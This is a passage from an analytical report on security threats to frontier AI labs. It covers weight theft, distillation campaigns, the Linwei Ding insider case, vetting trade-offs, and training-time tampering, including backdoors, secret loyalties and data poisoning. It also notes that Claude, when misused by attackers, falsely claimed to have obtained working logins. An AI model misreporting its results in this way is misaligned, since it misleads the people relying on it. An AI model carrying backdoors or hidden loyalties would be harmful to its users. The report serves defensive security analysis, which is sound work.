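The number of these vectors an attacker can use depends on its resources. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale. The budget for each capacity is the upper limit for a single operation.

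| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or foreign intelligence agency |
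| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state, for its top priorities |

RAND's OC3 category includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. Insiders have much less money and skill than syndicates but start with access to the lab, and RAND groups the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment. From OC4 upwards, attackers also have things that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

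The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Both the United States and China have capacity on this scale. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by a former FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If either government saw a rival lab as a threat to its survival, it could easily justify an OC5 operation. The maximum budget for one is $1 billion, less than the $1.6 billion that analysts estimate DeepSeek has spent on servers.

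Experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each level of attacker. A score roughly reflects the chance that one operation could use the vector successfully against an average technology company with only basic protections. For eight of the 38 vectors, OC1 to OC3 attackers got a 1 while OC4 or OC5 attackers scored higher, so a lab that has secured itself against criminals may still be vulnerable to a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found several vectors that even amateurs (OC1) could use to steal ideas, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, though these mostly depend on the lab making a mistake.

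The experts counted progress towards the weights as success, so a high score for a vector does not mean that the attacker will probably get them. If an operation needed four steps and had an 80% chance at each, it would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Repeated attempts improve the odds. Ten independent operations with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A state can withstand ten failures much more easily than a criminal group can, provided the victim does not catch it and retaliate.

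The scores are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that matter most here. Experts broadly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed much more about these two. RAND warns that its assessments may understate the threat, partly because the public knows only about attacks that were discovered and disclosed.

### Why labs limit outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each. The file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, and the time it takes to send depends on the connection:

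- At 1 gigabit per second, 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days.

An intruder could finish in one night with the faster connection, but with the slower one would have to go unnoticed for more than three months, by which time the lab might well have a better model. Labs therefore limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such controls.

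Such limits need not hinder customers, because text is tiny by comparison. At six bytes a word, 1 megabit per second is enough for about 20,000 English words a second. A large service needs far more bandwidth in total, but the lab can still spot a terabyte leaving a place that should send only text.

A limit works only on the connections it covers, so it doesn't protect a copy on a less secure system or stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. It also does very little to protect code. A program of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, is 2 megabytes and would take only 16 seconds to send over the slow connection.

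### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and let most employees use the model through an interface that does not allow copying, but researchers have to read, debate and change ideas to work with them. The same idea may exist in code, a design document, a chat message and the memories of 30 people, and a thief needs only one of these sources.

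Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out by observing the product. An insight may take a few sentences to express or tens of thousands of lines of code. Anyone could see that reasoning models worked once they were on sale, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

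The most valuable research ideas can be small and simple. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it before Google researchers published it in 2017. The experts in the RAND study worried most about human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees and listening to those who talk too freely at conferences or parties. An internal AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might also reveal a restricted technique to an employee who wasn't supposed to see it.

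The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information they need for their own work. Light versions place little burden on a lab. The strictest versions would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and some measures might need government help. These restrictions would slow research, and if they slowed it enough, rivals would get part of what they might have hoped to achieve by sabotage.

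Labs do not need to protect every idea this heavily, because other companies independently discover some of them within a few weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that determined labs can reduce the risk substantially. They also think a lab might reasonably guard its weights more closely than its insights if it believes thieves are more likely to want the weights.

### The distillation dispute

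Most of the public accusations against Chinese labs concern distillation, and people disagree about whether it is theft. RAND includes it among its 38 attack vectors. But labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. American companies object to rivals using false accounts, getting round bans on access from China and breaking terms of service to build competing products.

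Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) lists more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, more than 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the alleged exchanges.

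In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba. Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, describes a letter to senators and White House officials alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba had no comment. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. A lab might therefore miss such a campaign if it checks accounts one by one and doesn't look for coordinated use across thousands of them.

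On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made the American government's own accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the four companies that Anthropic had accused and adds StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

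The dates in the DeepSeek allegation are inconsistent. The advisory gives a period from late 2024 to mid-2025 and says that DeepSeek used the material to train its R1 and V3 models. But the American models it allegedly copied include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 first appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later updates, but then the stated period is wrong. The Moonshot list is odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any restrictions to use it.

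China replied the next day. The Commerce Ministry said the charges had no basis in evidence or law, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard, saying American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the AP.

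Chinese companies have probably trained on American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have all accused them of it, and the Chinese government's reply defends the practice more than it disputes the particulars. It is much less certain how much this training contributed to the Chinese models' performance. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and they measure how many answers the accounts collected, not how much those answers improved anybody's model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovation.

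The Chinese state's role is also unclear. Kundu reports that Anthropic's letter alleged government complicity, whereas the agencies said only that the government was likely aware. A government that knew what its companies were doing and let them continue might deserve blame, but that is very different from ordering an intelligence operation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about suspected campaigns, and the agencies recommend that labs make the copied answers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options that include shortening the model's visible reasoning and quietly moving suspected copiers to a weaker model. If a lab mistook an honest customer for a copier, it would be selling that customer a worse product without telling them.

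### Break-ins and leaks

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In the best-known lesser incidents, either the thief was apparently not a state or the target was not a frontier model.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an employee forum. This was a modest theft of insights, and the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company told its employees at the time but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024.

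Model weights have leaked too. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these models, and arguably both, among the most capable of their time. Both leaks seem to have come from people with authorized access, and neither shows signs of state involvement.

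The clearest evidence of what states can do comes from attacks on other technology. Google disclosed in January 2010 that hackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. *Wired* later reported that the intruders could also have altered source code.

The lack of a confirmed theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Advanced intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. On the other hand, no Chinese company has released an obvious copy of an American model, although a state that had stolen the weights could use them in secret.

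### How AI lowers the cost of breaking in

RAND's scale measures attackers largely by how many skilled people they can assemble and how long those people can work. AI can now do some of that work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

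If that were true of all the labour in an operation, ten people could do what would otherwise take 50 to 100. At the upper end, that is the difference in headcount between a criminal syndicate and a standard state operation on RAND's scale. The comparison overstates what the AI adds, because it would not give a syndicate legal cover or access to a telephone network. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to verify its account.

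Controlled tests since then support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small or poorly protected organisations. A frontier lab should be much harder to break into, although some of its suppliers may not be.

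The most capable AI for this purpose is probably still American, judging by the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. A Chinese group might therefore prefer to misuse an American model, as Anthropic says one did, but the company that runs the model can detect the misuse and shut down the accounts. If the group stole the weights of a good hacking model, it could run the model on its own machines, where the company could not detect or stop the misuse, and use it to make further thefts easier.

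Defenders have the same tools and can use them to find flaws in their own systems first. This helps most with software, and much less against an employee who takes a bribe or reveals secrets in a bar.

### What the thief can do with what it takes

A company that only distills a rival's models will stay behind that rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The agencies were more worried. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* summarises their argument that distillation lets Chinese companies keep closing the gap while spending less on research, electricity and compute. These views are compatible, because a follower can get closer without overtaking. Moonshot's K3 may be an example. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained it on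 a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet it still trailed the frontier in cyber skills. But Bessent's claim overlooks the possibility that a company could spend the money it saves through distillation on original research.

A thief with stolen weights would still need chips to use the model widely. The 1.05-terabyte model would need at least 14 Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold one copy, and more to do useful work. A criminal group could rent that many. A state that wanted 100,000 copies working on AI research would need at least 1.4 million H100s, or roughly 70% of China's total AI compute on Epoch AI's central estimates. China could certainly run a stolen model for its intelligence services and best researchers, but it would struggle to also offer the model to hundreds of millions of people.

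Stolen research ideas would let a lab do more with those chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 showing that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab using methods eight months out of date would need twice the compute to match its rival, unless it stole the newer methods.

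Better methods alone would not make up for the American advantage in chips. The United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. To offset that, the compute needed for a given result would have to halve nearly three times, so Chinese methods would have to be almost two years ahead of American ones, and theft could only bring them level. This comparison of national totals is crude, because American chips are divided among several competing labs and their customers, while a Chinese government determined to catch up could give one project a much larger share of China's chips.

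## Infiltrating or recruiting staff

Unlike a hacker, an employee of a frontier lab starts with a valid login, a good idea of which files matter, and a reason to open them. Employees also stay useful for longer than software flaws, which usually open one system and stop working once the lab fixes them. An employee keeps their access through upgrades and can answer follow-up questions, including which experiments failed. An attacker could start by asking an employee for documents and move on to sabotage later. A government weighing an attack would also like to know how close the lab is to a breakthrough, and an insider may be the only reliable way to find out.

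Trying to recruit an employee is riskier than hacking a computer, though. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported him, and the FBI arrested him.

### How an attacker gets someone inside

A planted agent is already working for the attacker when they apply for a job. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in Western companies under false identities, mainly to earn money. In 2024, one of them passed a background check and four video interviews at KnowBe4, an American company that provides security training. KnowBe4 caught him when his laptop began loading malicious software. A frontier lab would be harder to infiltrate this way because the agent would need to be skilled enough to be hired as a researcher. The agent might also wait years for access to anything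 valuable, and few attackers other than states would be that patient.

A recruited employee joins honestly and agrees to help later, perhaps for money or because of a grievance. American prosecutors said that Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees in this way to look up private details of the government's critics. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, but the other had fled to Saudi Arabia. Recruitment can begin with a seemingly innocent invitation. In 2017, Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, had a university in China invite a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk, and then asked for increasingly sensitive information. The engineer began cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

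A coerced employee helps because of a threat, often to somebody else. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China usually starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career, and can escalate to imprisoning relatives or intimidating people on American soil. They said it also pressures some American citizens of Chinese origin this way. The victim may be entirely loyal to the lab, so vetting for debts or extreme opinions would miss the danger.

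An insider can unwittingly help a saboteur, for example by installing an infected tool or explaining their work to a friendly stranger at a conference.

American intelligence services could use the same approaches against Chinese labs, though they would probably find it harder. In 2025, the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. But the *New York Times* reported that China dismantled much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012, killing or imprisoning at least a dozen sources. According to 2025 news reports, Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel.

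### Contractors, suppliers and evaluators

Many people with privileged access do not work for the lab. Technicians at companies that rent chips to a lab can reach the machines. Data contractors write and rate training examples, and so learn what the lab is trying to improve. Carelessness at these contractors could also help a spy. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI had kept confidential material about its work for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

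Outside evaluators are a harder case because the public benefits from their access. They test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. An evaluator who queries a model through a monitored interface can't copy the weights, but does learn what the model can do and where it is weak, which would be valuable to an attacker. An evaluator who works inside the lab may also hear research ideas. Labs could reduce the risk by vetting evaluators like employees and having them work on the lab's own machines. If labs excluded evaluators, outsiders would have to rely on the labs' own claims about how safe their models are.

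### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider theft from a frontier lab was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019 to write software that helped AI chips in its data centres run efficiently. The US Department of Justice sets out its case against him in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He allegedly took more than 1,000 files, after copying their contents into another format that helped him avoid immediate detection. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors presented more than 500 at trial. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have been useful to anyone building a computing facility to train models, but the trade secrets at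 issue did not include Google's model weights.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding started receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding later spent five months in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded a company, Zhisuan. One of its documents said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

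Google logged its employees' file transfers and limited access to the most sensitive material, yet it did not discover the main thefts until 19 months after they began. The events that exposed Ding took only a few weeks:

- On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything and did not mention the earlier files.
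- On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.
- On about 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads.
- On 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, the FBI searched his home.

Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked them to do it. If the colleague didn't know about the files, they were an unwitting insider.

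The logs became useful only after Ding promoted his company at a conference, which gave Google a reason to search them. A trained spy would have been more careful. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he did this after signing the statement.

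### The verdict and what followed

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Chhabria decided that they had not, and threw out the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing of the evidence seems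 to have been important. Chhabria wanted evidence of what Ding intended when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, but Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and his presentations citing state policy date from the end of 2023. In the ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

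On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 and serve two years of supervised release. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on the espionage counts.

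The sentence is in line with those for similar thefts. A former Broadcom engineer who took trade secrets to a Chinese start-up received eight months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving-car secrets from Google before joining Uber, received 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. An engineer who hopes to get rich abroad might accept the risk of a year in prison, and his sentence would not punish the state that recruited him.

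On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related firms. China's Commerce Ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported, although the indictment alleges that an affiliated company received 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Two months before the sanctions, a judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state, but Washington did not need that evidence because the law it used covers trade-secret theft in general.

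Ding's case shows that one engineer could take a lot of valuable material from a company with guards, logs and restricted access. It does not establish that China's government directed him. The first upload came before the first known email from Rongshu, so a company may not have recruited him to steal either. It is also unclear how much anyone gained. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the defence argued that many employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown he commercialised them.

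The case provides very little evidence about sabotage, because no charge accused Ding of altering or damaging anything. He wrote software for the machines that train models, so he may well have been able to introduce a fault. But unlike a thief, who can copy files he has permission to read and then leave, a saboteur has to change something, often in front of colleagues who review changes. The fault then has to go unnoticed long enough to do harm. The clearest public example of an insider interfering with training comes from China, where ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for disrupting one of its research projects.

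### What lab insiders told Gladstone AI

Ding's case came to court because Google caught him. Harris and Harris tried to find out about the cases that stay hidden, and concluded that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They base this partly on the assessment of a former defence official with long counterintelligence experience. A lab researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Other insiders said that states regularly stole model weights.

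Interviewees described a culture that puts speed ahead of security. Researchers recommend and hire people through their social networks, which outsiders can often map, and gossip about work spreads easily. Harris and Harris say they were receiving updates on companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. A former OpenAI researcher said that managers had left two security flaws unfixed for months, and that together the flaws would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable weights. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated". Some interviewees agreed that labs' security had improved over the previous year, though not enough to stop a state.

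These accounts are hard to check. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, much of the supporting detail is redacted, and former employees who talk to investigators may be unusually worried or unhappy. Gladstone also advises the US government on AI security, so it has a professional interest in the problem. "Penetrated" could mean that China has one contact in a lab who shares information or that it can read everything there. In one story, Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they could not check in with their handlers. That story passed from a dormitory assistant to counterintelligence staff to a former official before it reached Gladstone.

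Claims about lax culture are more credible than the claim of near-total penetration, because several insiders described the culture from experience and the authors saw some of it themselves. The distillation campaigns are a reason to doubt that Chinese companies routinely receive stolen weights, since a company with Claude's weights would have little need to ask Claude millions of questions through fake accounts. But Chinese intelligence could have the weights and keep them from companies, and research ideas could be leaking all the time.

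### What the defences cost

Limiting how many people have access reduces the number of insiders who could do harm. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action means that one traitor cannot carry it out alone. The table shows both effects, assuming that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker.

| People with access | Chance that at least one works for an attacker | Chance that at least two do |
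|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Cutting the group from 200 to 20 and requiring two approvals reduces the risk from 87% to about 2%. Real attackers would succeed more often than that, since a state that has recruited one person can ask them to suggest another. The second approver might also be too busy or trusting to check before agreeing, much as Ding's colleague scanned his badge for him. Researchers also lose time whenever they wait for approval.

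Anthropic introduced two-person approval for access to its weights in May 2025. Its security standard at the time did not require the company to withstand attacks by a state that specifically targeted it, including attacks through a compromised insider.

Access logs slow work down less, but somebody has to read them. A lab that investigates every unusual download will mostly bother honest people who are working late or changing projects. Logs are also much better at recording copied files than remembered ideas, and Harris and Harris point out that one expert can explain a valuable training method to another in about ten minutes.

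Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they have access. Harris and Harris want checks on relatives' locations and travel history, followed by continuous monitoring that could include searches of personal phones and laptops. Many researchers would dislike this, and some would probably work elsewhere. Even a good check produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, including four spies, and vetting catches three of the four but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The lab would have about 103 suspects, of whom about 100 would be innocent.

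Government security clearances would bring in information that companies don't have. But the experts Harris and Harris interviewed said the existing process is too slow and misses useful evidence, some of it publicly available. The labs also employ many foreign citizens, who have difficulty getting clearances.

### The dispute over foreign-born researchers

American AI depends heavily on people born abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include universities, so the share at frontier labs may be different. One of Gladstone's anonymous interviewees said that Chinese nationals were "a pretty high portion" of lab employees.

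People who favour tighter restrictions argue that China's government can pressure even honest employees if their families live there. A lab that ignored this would overlook one of the main ways to coerce its staff. Harris and Harris also acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI, and recommend expanding a programme that gives foreigners limited access to sensitive work at the US national laboratories.

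Restrictions could also strengthen the rival they are meant to hold back. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of the rocket scientist Tsien Hsue-shen over suspected communist ties. It let him leave in 1955 for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. Chinese AI researchers in America have mostly wanted to stay. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading ones who worked in the country in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. If labs pushed such people out, many could legally take their knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

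The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is the best evidence of what happens when the government focuses on one country in looking for spies. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, but only 19 cases included charges under the main law against trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, though many of the others were awaiting trial or outside the United States.

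Several cases against academics collapsed. *Convictions reversed for US chemical engineer accused of hiding China ties* (Gilbert, 2022) describes the prosecution of Feng Tao, a professor at the University of Kansas, for failing to disclose work at a Chinese university. A jury convicted him on four counts, and the judge reversed three of them for lack of evidence that he had obtained money or property by fraud. An appeals court overturned the fourth in 2024. The Initiative also covered real espionage, including Xu's attempt to get secrets from GE Aviation, but prosecutors often treated undisclosed ties to China as a sign of more serious wrongdoing.

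Suspicion also did harm. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The people who answered may have been more worried than average, but losing even a small part of its research staff would noticeably affect a lab.

Ding's prosecution came after the Initiative ended. The Wire China calls it exactly the kind of case the Justice Department wanted to concentrate on, an alleged brazen theft of critical technology. But Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

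Ding's behaviour was a much better warning sign than his nationality. He hid a second job from Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account, and had a colleague fake his presence in the office. A rule that excluded people like Ding, who had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, would have excluded a large part of the country's AI workforce. Labs can instead look for behaviour like his in everyone. They can also ask everyone with access to model weights whether a foreign government could threaten their family. Employees who expect to be fired for reporting such a threat have a good reason to keep quiet, so labs can promise that anyone who reports one will get help and keep their job.

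## Tampering with models during training

Instead of stealing a model, an attacker could tamper with it during training, and could be after any of three results:

- A degraded training run, which produces a model that is worse than it should be, or late.
- A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A coding model might write sound software until it meets a particular phrase, and then start leaving security holes.
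- A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests without the model's users knowing. It may need no fixed signal at all.

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that governments and companies have neglected these dangers. Outages cost a company money immediately and researchers have studied theft a good deal, but nobody has produced work on tampering equivalent to RAND's work on model weights. They worry least about models with a broad political slant, such as a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, because the slant would appear in many answers and evaluators could find it by asking about sensitive topics.

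### Who can reach the model, and when

A lab starts by collecting data, mostly text and code from the public internet. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data. The lab then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, mostly private set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Finally, the lab deploys the model on the servers that customers use.

Outsiders can try to tamper with a model at the start of training, because anyone can publish a web page. But they can't control whether the lab collects the page, whether its filters discard it, or whether later training undoes the effect. Fine-tuning is a better target, though tampering with it usually requires an insider, a contractor or a hacker already inside the network. Such a person could find out how the filters work, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs check private fine-tuning data less carefully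 than data from the internet. At deployment, someone with access to the servers could replace the approved model with a tampered one, even if the training data was clean.

| Stage | Who could tamper | Signs of a degraded model | Signs of a backdoor or secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who publishes online | Unusual amounts of junk | A few odd documents among billions |
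| Pretraining | Insiders and intruders | Slow progress or a sudden jump in errors | Probably none, unless the lab checks the data |
| Fine-tuning | Insiders, contractors and, to a small extent, users who rate answers | Lower test scores | Strange examples, if anybody reads them |
| Deployment | Insiders and intruders | Worse answers than in testing | A file that differs from the approved one |

Labs can catch a model swapped at deployment by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with that of the approved version. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

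### A worse model, or a late one

An attacker who wants to delay a lab could corrupt its training data, alter the model's weights or introduce faults into the training software. Banerjee and Aarne think a lab would notice corrupted data or altered weights fairly easily, because labs regularly test their models and save copies during training, so a sudden loss of ability would stand out. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee is less confident that labs in a hurry would check. He adds that some damage could make a model worse at real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a lab might see a drop in performance without finding the cause.

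Deliberate faults in the training software are harder to tell from accidental ones. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, nearly eight a day, and blamed most of them on hardware. A deliberate fault could go unnoticed among so many interruptions for quite a while. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis but consider them quite plausible in an intense arms race.

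Saved copies of a model limit how long sabotage can delay its training. Suppose a training run should take 100 days. A hidden inefficiency that adds 10% to the running time delays the lab by 10 days. If an attacker introduces a fault on day 20 and the lab finds it on day 80, the lab loses 60 days if it has to go back to its day-20 copy. Neither delay is close to the American lead of about half a year, so to erase that lead the attacker would have to succeed several times or damage something the lab reuses in every run.

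ByteDance dismissed the intern and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said that he had not affected its commercial models and that some reports of the damage were exaggerated. There is no sign that a foreign state was behind the sabotage.

States have tampered with rivals' nuclear programmes in similar ways. Stuxnet showed Iranian operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges, so they had reason to look elsewhere for the fault. In 2000 the CIA's Operation Merlin passed Iran deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon. James Risen, the journalist who revealed the operation, wrote that the Russian scientist who delivered the plans noticed a flaw and told the Iranians. CIA officials disputed Risen's account in court. If Risen was right, the operation may have taught Iran something useful. Banerjee knows of few other successful cases,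 but neither side would publicise one.

### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model's pretraining data required controlling a certain percentage of it, which would mean an enormous amount of text for a large model. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

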